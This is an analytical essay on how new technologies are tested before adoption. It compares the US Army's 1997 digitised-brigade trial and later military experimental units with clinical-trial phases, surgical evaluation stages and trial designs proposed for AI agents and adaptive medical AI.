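The brigade changed too many things at once to show what each one did. Suppose the new map display saved ten vehicles, but an overloaded radio network delayed an order and lost ten others. Total losses would be unchanged, even though the Army should keep the display and repair the network. To separate the effects, it would have to repeat the battle with different combinations of equipment, and ten devices that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations. Statistical designs can require far fewer runs, but normally still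 more than the number of devices. The Army had a single two-week rotation, and its planners conceded that isolating each system's contribution was "impossible".

The soldiers' skills were also changing, so when a crew failed to use its display, an observer could not easily tell whether the display was poor or the crew needed more practice.

Only one brigade received the computers, so there was one unit of assignment, however many vehicles took part. Brigades differ in their commanders, missions and luck. Friendly-fire kills also come in clusters, since a company that mistakes a neighbouring platoon for the enemy may destroy four vehicles in a minute. A few such mistakes could account for much of the rise to 32. Strayer reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation that had long studied the training centre, estimated that statistically meaningful results would take at least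 twelve rotations. At one rotation a month, twelve would have occupied the centre for a year.

The results of one rotation are poor evidence that the computers caused the rise in friendly fire or that computers can't help a brigade. But the brigade showed no gain, and a very large benefit would probably have been visible even in so small a sample.

Much of the equipment was unfinished, and some of it stood in for equipment that did not yet exist. The computer for soldiers on foot needed 70 pounds of batteries for a day's use. This was a good reason not to issue that model, but the Army could learn little from it about what a lighter one would do. When equipment is unfinished, a sponsor can also blame any failure on the prototype and credit any success to the idea. The only way to prevent this is to state beforehand which failures would count against the idea.

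Other conditions favoured the brigade. Hanna reports that 1,200 contractor staff from 48 companies gave advice, maintenance and technical support at the centre, or roughly one for every four soldiers. An ordinary brigade might not have that support in a war. The opposing force was also not allowed to jam or break into the network. Hanna attributes this to the trial's focus on organisation and procedures, but a real enemy would have attacked the network early. The brigade showed no measurable gain even with these advantages, which makes the test office's finding somewhat more worrying.

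The last problem was that the evaluation was not fully independent. Hartzog's command wrote the hypothesis and chose the technologies, and Hartzog then announced the success rate. The organisations promoting individual technologies drafted the plans for assessing them, which the Army's test command revised. Those organisations knew the equipment best and had good reason to be involved, but they also had an interest in the results. Most of the evidence was opinion, which is easier to slant than a count of destroyed vehicles.

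A helicopter test from the same decade avoided several of these problems. When the Army compared its new Apache Longbow attack helicopter with the older Apache, the Pentagon's test office insisted that a company of the older helicopters take part in the same gunnery trials and mock battles. GAO's auditors report that the new model scored 300 "instances of lethality" to the old one's 75, was about eight times as survivable, and had no friendly-fire incidents, compared with 34 for the old one. Both models faced the same kinds of test, so the differences are much easier to attribute to the helicopter. The question was also easier, because one helicopter can replace another in a company, whereas a network changes the work of everyone connected to it.

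### RAND's remedy, and what the trial did achieve

RAND's researchers proposed that planners start from the decision and work backwards. Strayer, Hoivik and Hocevar (2000) set out the steps of this "decision-to-experiment ladder" in *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions*. The planner names the issue and the decision to be made, works out what argument would justify that decision, and identifies the hypotheses the argument depends on. The planner then designs an experiment to test those hypotheses and chooses what to measure.

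The vehicle screens are a good example. Hanna thought the network was far more useful to senior commanders than to soldiers in contact with the enemy, yet in November 1997 the Army's target was about 62,000 sets. The decision would be whether to buy a screen for every vehicle or only for commanders. The cheaper option makes sense only if crews in a fight rarely use their screens and do no better with them. The Army could have tested this without assessing 71 other inventions at the same time. It could have had companies make similar attacks, some with screens in every vehicle and some with screens only for the commanders, and compared their losses.

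Vye, Bankes and Lucas added two tools in *Improving the Analytic Contribution of Advanced Warfighting Experiments* (1998). Statistical design helps planners choose which combinations to try when they cannot try them all. Exploratory modelling runs a computer model under many different assumptions to see which conclusions hold across them. A model can simulate the same battle a thousand times, which is impossible in exercises with soldiers, but real exercises are still needed to check whether its assumptions are sensible, particularly about how tired people use a screen.

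The 1997 trial did include at least one comparison that fitted RAND's approach, because it tested alternatives side by side to answer a narrow question. The Army installed different versions of the vehicle computer and found that a toughened commercial machine costing $20,000 performed as well as a military model costing $100,000, so it knew which one to buy.

The trial also helped developers improve their products. Strayer and colleagues surveyed the managers and user representatives of 35 of the technologies about the Army testers' recommendations. Respondents reported that 52 per cent of the recommendations had been fully or mostly carried out and 30 per cent not at all, usually for lack of money. Managers generally reported more benefit when they could name the decision they faced and shape their part of the trial to suit it. These figures probably overstate the trial's benefits, because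 only 38 of 67 people replied and the survey left out cancelled projects for which the researchers could find no representative.

### Buying before testing

Clearer evidence might have changed little, because the Army had already set its timetable. In August 1997, five months after the desert trial, it announced that the 4th Infantry Division would be its first digitised division. The division was to have its main systems by December 2000, but GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1999) pointed out that the decisive test of the central system, the network of vehicle screens, was not due until November 2001.

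According to the auditors, the Army would equip the division without knowing whether the vehicle network worked well enough in the field, how several other systems performed, whether the command posts could share data automatically, or whether any of this had raised lethality, survivability or tempo. The last question was the 1997 hypothesis, which was still unresolved more than two years later. By then, the Army planned to spend $20.8 billion on digitisation from 2000 to 2005.

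The Army's system for planning manoeuvres shows how a programme can get around a gate. The Pentagon's test office had judged an early version neither effective nor suitable, so the Army did not receive permission for full production. It then sought limited production, enough for the first division and the first corps.

The Army was buying far more systems than it needed for a division-level test, though some early buying was unavoidable because a division must have a network before it can test it. Nextgov's *GAO report*, a news article on the audit, puts the purchases at $128.5 million by the end of fiscal 2001, for about two-thirds of the systems a whole corps would need. It also quotes Martin Libicki, an analyst at RAND, who called the results of earlier field trials mediocre but still thought the investment wise, because nobody knew what threats the Army would face.

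The Pentagon replied that the Army had given a detailed justification for its plan. In Route Fifty's *GAO questions digital battlefield plan* (1999), a spokesman for the 4th Division said that everything he had heard from soldiers who had used the system at the training centre was favourable. The brigade of 1997 had also liked its screens. Soldiers' approval matters because people tend not to use tools they dislike, but it cannot replace a count of losses.

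GAO's *Battlefield Automation* report of July 2000 found that the Army had already cut its estimate of how many soldiers it needed because it expected benefits from systems still in development or testing. According to Nextgov's *Report card* (2001), the test office saw significant improvement in the vehicle network but warned that it might not work at the scale of a division. The Army had chosen to equip a division before it knew whether the network would work at that scale.

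### Transformation in Contact

The Army's current programme, Transformation in Contact, gives new equipment to working brigades and lets them reorganise around it during demanding exercises. It began in 2024 with three brigades. In November 2025 an armoured brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division took 39 new or emerging systems to the desert training centre that hosted the 1997 trial.

*Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed* (Yano, 2026) describes the rotation from the perspective of the Army's evaluators, for whom Yano works. Before the main battle, the brigade spent three days experimenting in small attacks with limited objectives. This partly addresses the 1997 confusion between poor equipment and unpractised crews, because soldiers could make their first mistakes before the results counted. Three days is still a short time to learn 39 systems.

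This time the evaluators gave senior leaders a report every day, instead of archiving the data and delivering their findings months later, as they used to. They surveyed soldiers with standard questionnaires on how easy each system was to use, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 so that commanders could compare systems. When the brigade needed more help, extra analysts and data collectors arrived within 72 hours.

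Daily reports let a brigade correct a mistake while it still matters, but they also make the evaluators part of the event they are evaluating. Yano writes that the evaluators changed their databases and the timing of their surveys as the commander's priorities changed, which makes sense for helping the brigade improve but is awkward for assessing it independently. A questionnaire score of 90 for ease of use also doesn't measure lethality, because a drone can be easy to fly and make no difference to the battle.

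The most informative evidence may have come by accident, when heavy winds grounded the brigade's drones and its losses rose. For a short time the same soldiers were fighting the same opponent without one part of their equipment, which is much closer to a proper comparison than anything in the 1997 trial. It is not conclusive, because wind and dust hinder people in other ways and the battle had moved on in the meantime. Evaluators could test the effect deliberately by grounding the drones on randomly chosen days and comparing losses on days with and without them. This would also give the brigade useful practice at fighting without drones.

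The commander, Colonel José Reyes, said that the rotation had "validated" the brigade's methods and new organisation. In DVIDS's *Black Jack brigade drives Transforming in Contact at NTC rotation 26-02*, an article from the military's own news service, he also said it "proved we now own the solution" to the problems seen in Ukraine. Putting all the brigade's heavy mortars under a single headquarters may well have been an improvement, since the brigade's leaders said that the mortars then fired faster and more accurately. But Reyes was judging his own brigade, and one rotation against a training opponent can't prove that it has solved the problems seen in Ukraine.

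The Hawaii exercise of the same month included about 75 experiments. Defense One reported that a brigade commander there told the Army's vice chief of staff about the "cognitive overload" he had seen with so many new devices in use. When the power failed, he said, he relied on the paper map in his pocket. This is a reason to try many devices together. Each might have passed a test of its own, and only a unit that carried all of them could discover that people cannot attend to them all. An army needs combined trials to find out how the tools interact, as well as separate trials to decide which ones to keep.

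In Hawaii, too, the Army began the wider rollout before it had the results. Only one brigade of the 25th Infantry Division had been among the original three, but the Army had since extended the programme to all the division's brigades. The division's senior enlisted soldier expected the entire division to have restructured by the end of the exercise.

### Smaller units for robots and uncrewed aircraft

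The robotics platoon in Georgia had a more manageable task because it tried only a limited set of air and ground robots. Its most useful finding was that riflemen opened fire before the robots had made contact. This finding did not depend on a large sample, because observers could see the cause and effect in the same attack. The remedy was also obvious. Small units are well suited to finding out how something goes wrong, rather than how often.

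The platoon's evidence about overall benefit is weaker. Young and Winstead write that its air section had "tremendous success" in destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired, but they give no count and no comparison with a platoon without drones. Company representatives helped the soldiers during the first stage of training, and several of the machines were stand-ins, including a reconnaissance drone on loan from its maker, Anduril. The platoon did fight alongside two battalions at the desert centre, which made its findings less dependent on one commander. The Army's next planned step was only to give prototype sets of the equipment to two ordinary units, which would develop their own methods.

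The US Air Force has a comparable organisation, the Experimental Operations Unit, for uncrewed combat aircraft that are meant to fly partly on their own and sometimes alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants at least 1,000 of these aircraft. The unit began as a detachment in 2023, and the Air Force raised it to squadron level in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’*. Its task is to write a "playbook" of tactics before the aircraft reach ordinary squadrons.

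In April 2026 the unit flew Anduril's prototype from a simulated forward base in California, about six months after the aircraft's first flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that ordinary operators rather than engineers or test pilots controlled every flight. They used a rugged laptop to load the mission, start the take-off and send the aircraft new orders in flight. Anduril said that a handful of maintainers with a few days' training could maintain the aircraft. Air Force photographs show Anduril's technicians working on the aircraft alongside the maintainers, so these flights don't show how the maintainers would manage alone.

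This arrangement is better than the one of 1997 in two respects. The unit concentrates on one kind of machine, and a separate test wing at the same base still does the developmental testing, which checks whether the aircraft works, so the experimental unit can focus on how to use it. The trials have also grown in steps. In July the unit flew the aircraft with crewed ones in simulated missions in Nevada. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft would next join an exercise called Emerald Flag. By November the unit was also flying a different uncrewed aircraft with the Air Force's research laboratory, as Singsit (2026) describes in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*.

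Spending plans are again ahead of the evidence. The White House proposed nearly $1 billion to start buying the aircraft in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, while the House of Representatives voted to cut the programme's research funds by nearly $137 million. In the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, defended the pace by saying that an "85% solution" today is infinitely better than a perfect one that never arrives. That is true, but the usual alternative is a better aircraft that arrives later, and the choice depends on what the missing 15 per cent contains. Tactics can compensate for a short range, but sometimes mistaking a friend for an enemy is a much more serious fault.

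### What has improved since 1997, and what the auditors found

| Weakness in 1997 | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many changes at once | Persists in the large exercises; the robotics platoon and the aircraft unit have narrower tasks |
| One brigade as the whole sample | Partly mended, because several brigades now take part |
| Immature equipment | Persists, mostly by choice, because the services want soldiers to use prototypes early |
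| Extra support from makers | Persists in the robotics platoon and the aircraft unit |
| A sponsor who judges the result | Persists, although evaluators now give leaders daily reports |

The larger sample is the most valuable of these changes. Summers (2026), in *III Armored Corps Army Transformation Standardization Initiative Summit*, reports that the 3rd Infantry Division is designing its armoured units through a series of simulations, a command-post exercise and two desert rotations. One of its brigades had already taken part in an exercise in Germany. This resembles RAND's mixture of models and live trials. But the rotations would form a proper sample only if the brigades tried the same equipment and measured the same things. The division is still deciding which technology and organisation it wants.

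Outside scrutiny matters more because the last weakness has persisted. GAO's auditors studied 13 weapons programmes in 1997 and concluded that the test office's oversight had made testing more thorough and realistic. They attributed this to the office's independence, including its right to report directly to Congress. Officials in the armed services often thought the extra tests wasted time and money. Although the office could not stop a service from issuing a system that had tested badly, it could put the result on record.

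That safeguard has since weakened. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports on a GAO finding that staff cuts have let weapons reach the troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. A commander can plan around a known fault, perhaps by keeping a vehicle off soft ground, but if nobody has recorded the fault, the first unit to rely on the vehicle will discover it.

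Congress's researchers again raise the question of measurement in *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organization* (Feickert and M'Bai, 2026), which lists measures of effectiveness among the open issues in the Army's current reorganisation. That reorganisation is much broader than the trials with brigades. Army Times' *Army transformation plan could undermine infantry brigades* reported that the Army had no metrics to assess whether the reorganisation was working. In June 2026 lawmakers moved to make the Army explain its plans in detail. Myers (2026), in *Lawmakers aim to force the Army to detail its transformation plans*, quotes an official suggesting that "parochial interests" might lie behind the demand. Some members of Congress probably do have bases or factories to protect, but the Army needs measures of success whatever their motives.

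GAO has also examined the Army's newest battlefield network, which the Army has introduced in two divisions, the 25th and the 4th. The 4th also supplied the digitised brigade of 1997. *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, found that the Army was following some good practices for developing a product in repeated short cycles, but needed better information on schedule and cost before extending the network to the rest of the force. GAO compared the Army's plans, test results and contracts with its own list of leading practices, so the audit does not show whether a brigade fights better with the network. One recommendation, which GAO lists as open, concerns the fiscal 2028 budget request, for which GAO would accept a range of expected costs instead of a single figure.

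## What does each phase of a clinical trial establish?

A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen evidence from trials in people, so it can rarely do what the US Army did with its digital network and go ahead before the results are in. Developers gather this evidence in phases. Each phase usually exposes more people to the drug than the last, and addresses a question that would have been too dangerous or too expensive to study earlier. The trial sizes below are the ones the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, gives the public as typical. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller, and vaccine trials can be much larger.

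| Phase | Question | People | Comparison | Decision | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Lower doses, sometimes a placebo | Whether to go on, and at what dose | Whether the drug helps anyone |
| II | Are there early signs that it works? | Up to several hundred | Other doses, a placebo or past patients | Whether to pay for a large trial | Whether the early signs lead to longer or better lives |
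| III | Does it do more good than harm, compared with the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | A randomly chosen control group | Whether the regulator allows its sale | Rare or late harms, and effects on patients the trial left out |
| IV | What happens in ordinary use? | Thousands or more | Often none | Whether to add warnings or withdraw the drug | Harms that nobody reports |

### The first doses

On 13 March 2006 a contract research company in London began the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates cells of the immune system. Animal tests had detected no toxic effects. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the volunteers in hospital, described the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Eight healthy young men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of salt water. Within 16 hours all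 six men given the drug were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but one needed 21 days of intensive care.

The infusions started ten minutes apart, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. The drug took between 50 and 90 minutes to cause severe headaches and about four hours to lower the men's blood pressure, so the staff had treated nearly everyone before anyone looked ill. If they had waited a day between volunteers, the drug would probably have put one man in intensive care instead of six.

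A gap between doses is useful only if someone can see the result of one dose before the next is given. Under the trial's protocol, blood samples taken eight hours after the dose went to an outside laboratory, and the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

The starting dose had looked cautious because the company had calculated it as a fraction of a dose that appeared harmless in animals. But a slight difference between the monkey and human versions of the drug's target may have made the drug far more potent in people. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, adds that monkeys had released low levels of the same inflammatory proteins, which should have prompted more caution.

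The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations. The European Medicines Agency later adopted them, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. The group recommended that volunteers in first-in-human trials receive a new drug one after another, with time to observe each. It also recommended that independent experts advise on high-risk trials before approval, as Applied Clinical Trials reported.

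Eight people were enough to show that the drug was dangerous, because six healthy young men almost never suffer organ failure on the same day. The match between who received the drug and who fell ill is only moderately strong evidence by itself. If the drug had been harmless and six of the eight men had been about to fall ill anyway, the chance that those six were exactly the ones who received it would have been 1 in 28.

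### Raising the dose three patients at a time

Most harms are less dramatic, and researchers have to find out how they increase with the dose. In cancer trials they usually look for the highest dose that carries an acceptable risk of a "dose-limiting toxicity", a serious side effect that disrupts the patient's usual activities and needs treatment. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, set out the most common rule, known as "3+3":

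1. Treat three patients at the starting dose, entering them one at a time and at least seven days apart.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle of treatment, give three new patients the next dose up.
3. If one of the three has such a toxicity, treat three more patients at the same dose.
4. If that makes exactly one in six, go up to the next dose.
5. If two or more patients at a dose have such a toxicity, stop.
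6. Recommend either the dose at which the trial stopped or the one below it.

Any doctor can apply the rule without a statistician, but it often lets through the wrong dose. If *p* is the true risk of toxicity at a given dose, the trial moves to the next higher dose when none of three patients has a toxicity, or when one of the first three does and none of the next three. The chance of moving up is therefore (1 − *p*)³ × [1 + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²]. A dose that seriously harms one patient in ten passes 91 per cent of the time, one that harms a quarter of patients passes 60 per cent of the time, and one that harms half of them still passes 17 per cent of the time.

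Jaki and colleagues make the same point with confidence intervals. If one of three patients has a toxicity, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 90.6 per cent. If two of six do, the range is still 4.3 to 77.7 per cent.

They recommend against the 3+3 rule, partly because it doesn't use results from other doses. They prefer the continual reassessment method, in which a statistical model uses the results of every patient so far to estimate how risk rises with dose. The next patient then receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Adaptive designs of this kind treat 55 per cent of patients at the best dose, compared with 35 per cent under 3+3, according to one estimate they cite. Yet 96.7 per cent of the Phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the simpler rule, perhaps only because it is easy to explain.

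Some researchers raise the dose faster at first, one patient at a time, before switching to groups of three. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* describes a trial of an antibody against bowel cancer in which each new patient may receive up to double the previous patient's dose. The trial switches to groups of three after the first moderate side effect, or once the dose reaches a set level. A safety review committee judges the increases.

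### Early signs and the large trial

Phase II trials often measure something that changes quickly, such as tumour size, because measuring survival would take years. These quick measures can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo in survivors whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to treatment. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

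The drugs had done exactly what the early measure required, much like the Army's digital prototypes in 1997.

A large Phase III trial has four main safeguards against such mistakes. One is randomisation, which means that chance decides who receives the drug. If doctors chose, they might give it to their sickest patients, or to those fit enough to cope with it, and the results would reflect the choice of patients as well as the drug. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even for characteristics nobody has thought to measure. The Army's trial of its digitised brigade did not use random assignment.

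Blinding means hiding which treatment each patient receives from the patients themselves, and preferably also from their doctors and the people who assess the results. It prevents people's expectations from affecting the outcome or their reports of it. Blinding matters little for counting deaths, but a great deal for questionnaires like those the Army gave its soldiers.

Researchers also name the trial's main endpoint, the outcome that will decide success, before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report whichever came out well. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to affect any one outcome, and a trial measures twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

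An independent monitoring board examines the results while the trial is still running, and the researchers remain blind to them. The board can stop a trial that is harming people, as one did with encainide and flecainide in 1989. It also keeps the sponsor from stopping when the results look good by chance. Someone who checks the results five times and stops as soon as they pass the usual 5 per cent test has about a 14 per cent chance of concluding that a drug with no effect is effective or harmful, so boards generally require stronger evidence at early checks.

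An independent monitoring board, which has no equivalent in an experimental brigade, can also control when a small trial advances. *Tolerogenic dendritic cell-based treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS)*, a protocol for two Phase I trials, allows researchers to raise the dose only when every patient at the current dose has completed three months of follow-up and the board is satisfied with the results.

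Phase III trials are large because useful benefits are often small. Researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the complication rate from 10 to 8 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

The FDA long expected two such trials. With the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. But Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals have most often rested on a single study. The FDA now has a one-trial approval standard, which Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* discusses from the suppliers' point of view. The agency is also trying to shorten the wait before human trials begin, with a pilot announced in August in *America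 Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Medicine is still the strictest of the three traditions, but final approval has become easier to get.

### How many drugs pass, and what comes to light later

Between 2014 and 2023, 47.3 per cent of drug programmes in Phase I passed, as did 28.0 per cent of those in Phase II and 55.0 per cent of those in Phase III. Regulators approved 91.8 per cent of the applications that followed. These figures come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis of nearly 11,000 programmes by the data company Citeline. At these rates, of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach the regulator and 67 win approval.

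*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 14.3 per cent from Phase I to approval, with a range of 8 to 23 per cent between companies. Part of the gap between this figure and Citeline's probably comes from different counting methods. Citeline treats each use of a drug as a separate programme, so a drug that fails against four cancers and works against a fifth has a success rate of 20 per cent. Schuhmacher and colleagues measured the likelihood of a drug's first approval, and they studied only leading companies.

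Companies sometimes drop drugs that are neither dangerous nor useless. Chancellor names poor commercial prospects as a leading reason. Phase I success fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to under 40 per cent in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes partly to companies looking for signs of benefit earlier. A lower pass rate can therefore mean that Phase I is screening out weak drugs before companies pay for large trials.

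A high pass rate in one phase needs checking against the next for the same reason. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies using AI to develop drugs had a 75 per cent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years. Their Phase II success rate was about the same as that of similar companies, but it should have been lower if AI had merely helped weak drugs pass Phase I. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

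Even the drugs that pass every gate bring surprises. How many turn out to have a serious safety problem depends on what counts as serious:

- *How safe are new drugs?* counted withdrawals. Of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.
- *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* counted withdrawals and official safety letters to health professionals in four countries. These affected 53 of the 185 drugs approved in the EU from 2001 to 2010, or 29 per cent.
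- *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counted every safety action by the FDA, including new warnings on the label. Of 52 cancer drugs that received early approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 had at least one. Six received a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons.

For the cancer drugs, the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, and doctors were prescribing the drugs throughout that time. Surveillance limits harm only if someone notices a problem, reports it and has the power to act. Doctors report suspected side effects to regulators, but nobody knows how many they miss, and there is often no control group to show how many patients would have fallen ill without the drug.

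### Where an AI agent differs from a drug

A drug company has to make the same substance after Phase III as during it, but an AI agent may change several times a year, sometimes without its users noticing. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a supplier's new model can change how a product behaves even if the product's own code stays the same. A hospital that tested the product in March may therefore find that it behaves differently in June.

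The result also depends much more on the users and their workplace than it does with a drug. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but then failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject photographs or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. Running the system in shadow mode in those clinics might have revealed the bad photographs, but not whether the nurses would trust its answers.

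Blinding is seldom possible either, since a clerk knows whether an agent is drafting the letters. But an organisation can fairly easily keep this from the people who judge the letters.

Some parts of the drug model still carry over. A company can start an agent with few permissions and add more in steps, as a trial does with doses. The lesson of TGN1412, to wait long enough for harm to appear before treating the next volunteer, applies too. If an agent's wrong refunds come to light only at the monthly audit, a company that widens the agent's permissions every week does so before it can see the errors made at the previous step.

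### Surgery as a closer model

New operations are more like AI agents than drugs are, because surgeons change them as they learn and results depend on practice. *The Learning Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) covered 55 surgeons who had begun removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery. They injured a bile duct in 15 of 8,839 operations. Moore and Bennett estimated from these injuries that the risk was 1.7 per cent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 per cent by the fiftieth. On these estimates, a trial run by beginners would have shown ten times the rate of bile duct injury of one run by experienced surgeons.

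In 2009 a group led by the surgeon Peter McCulloch published a set of stages for testing new operations, called IDEAL after the initials of its five stages:

1. **Idea.** A surgeon tries the operation on one patient or a few, and reports it whether or not it succeeds.
2. **Development.** A small team operates on perhaps a few dozen patients and keeps improving the technique. It records every change and every patient in order, so that failures cannot quietly disappear.
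3. **Exploration.** Surgeons at several hospitals learn the operation. They track how quickly they improve, and agree what the standard version is, whom it suits and what a trial should measure.
4. **Assessment.** Researchers compare the operation with the usual treatment, preferably in a randomised trial.
5. **Long-term study.** Hospitals record results in a shared register to catch rare and late problems.

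An experimental unit such as Kinnard's helicopter division serves the same purpose as the development and exploration stages, but the Army then skipped the randomised comparison and went straight to adoption. A chronological record of every change would also have helped historians work out which of Kinnard's corrections mattered.

IDEAL depends on someone deciding when to stop improving the technique and start comparing it with the alternatives. The health economist Martin Buxton observed that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, suddenly, it is too late. Surgeons may refuse to randomise patients once they are convinced that an operation works, and the Army's digital network reached a similar point once the Army had bought most of the equipment. Agreeing at the outset on what would trigger the comparison, such as three months without a major change, would reduce the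 risk of starting it too late.

Researchers have already adapted this approach to medical AI. In 2022 a group led by Baptiste Vasey published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI that advises clinicians in live care. Researchers who follow it report how often clinicians agreed with the system, how their use of it changed with practice, and whether anyone modified it during the study. The guideline does not specify how good the results must be before more patients are exposed to the system.

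### Randomising whole workplaces

Once a technique is stable enough to compare, researchers have to choose the unit of assignment. Randomising individual patients would be a poor way to test an AI agent in a clinic. A doctor who learns something from the agent's advice about one patient may use it on a patient in the control group, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole clinics.

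Randomising whole clinics reduces the effective sample size, because patients at the same clinic share doctors, habits and a neighbourhood. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between clinics. With *m* patients per clinic, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. If ρ is 0.05 and twenty clinics treat 100 patients each, the multiplier is 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 individually randomised ones. Forty clinics with 50 patients each would provide as much as 580. A company testing an agent in its call centres would therefore learn more by adding centres than by adding calls, and a trial at one centre would have the same problem as the Army had with its single brigade.

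Some organisations do not want to leave half their sites without the new tool. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites start without it and switch over in random order until every site has it. With twelve offices, two might switch each month for six months. Researchers can compare each office with its own past and with offices that have not yet switched. A trial of hepatitis B vaccine made the design known in the 1980s in the Gambia, which had too little capacity to start vaccinating everywhere at once.

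Manz and colleagues used a stepped-wedge trial in 2020 to test software that predicted which cancer patients were likely to die within six months. Groups of clinicians in Pennsylvania started receiving lists of these patients, with reminders to talk with them about their wishes, in random order. The share of patient visits with such a conversation on record rose from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent. Because the predictions and reminders came together, the trial could not separate their effects. The trial is still much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general rise in such conversations would also have appeared among the clinicians who had not yet started receiving them.

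The design has weaknesses that matter for AI agents. More offices have the tool in later months, so researchers have to separate its effect from anything else that changed over time. If the supplier replaces the model in the fourth month, the offices that switch last will never have used the old one, which makes the effect of the new version hard to separate from the order of switching. The plan also ends with the tool in every office, and the results can change that only if someone has the authority to stop between steps.

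### Testing a system that keeps changing

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose "dynamic deployment", in which a system keeps changing while a hospital uses it and researchers continuously measure the results. In what they call the linear model, developers train a system, freeze it and then put it to use. Under dynamic deployment, if readmissions rise or doctors spend longer on each note, the hospital might retrain the model, switch to another supplier, redesign the screen or give staff more training.

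Rosenthal and colleagues count the users, their training and the way the software fits into the day's work as parts of the treatment, and judge the whole by results such as patients' health. This is the closest medical counterpart to an experimental unit. As with the digitised brigade, a hospital may see that results have improved without knowing why. They accept this drawback because they think the whole system's performance matters more than each part's contribution.

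They cite the continual reassessment method, which researchers have used in early drug trials for more than thirty years, as a precedent, but the likeness is only partial. Those trials keep updating the model used to choose the next patient's dose while testing the same drug throughout, so results from the first patient still apply to the last. When the treatment itself changes, earlier results gradually become less relevant.

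Regulators face the same difficulty more acutely because they must approve something specific. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* explains that traditional device rules assume a manufacturer can establish safety once and that performance will then stay stable. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* adds an ethical concern, that an update during a trial may reach patients before anyone has validated it. Many manufacturers avoid the problem by switching off learning when they release a product. According to *Who moved my scan?*, they do this so that they don't have to seek FDA approval again. In the EU, a significant change to the algorithm requires a new assessment, as *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes.

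A control group answers part of the objection. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest a randomised trial comparing hospitals that have a changing system with hospitals that don't. This would show whether having such a system helped on average over the period, but not whether the version in use on the last day was safe, since ten good months could outweigh a harmful update in the eleventh.

A regulator can also approve the procedure for making changes. Under an FDA "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer states in advance what it may change and how it will test each change. This suits foreseeable updates, such as retraining on scans from a new machine, but a manufacturer would probably struggle to describe in advance what a different supplier's next model will do.

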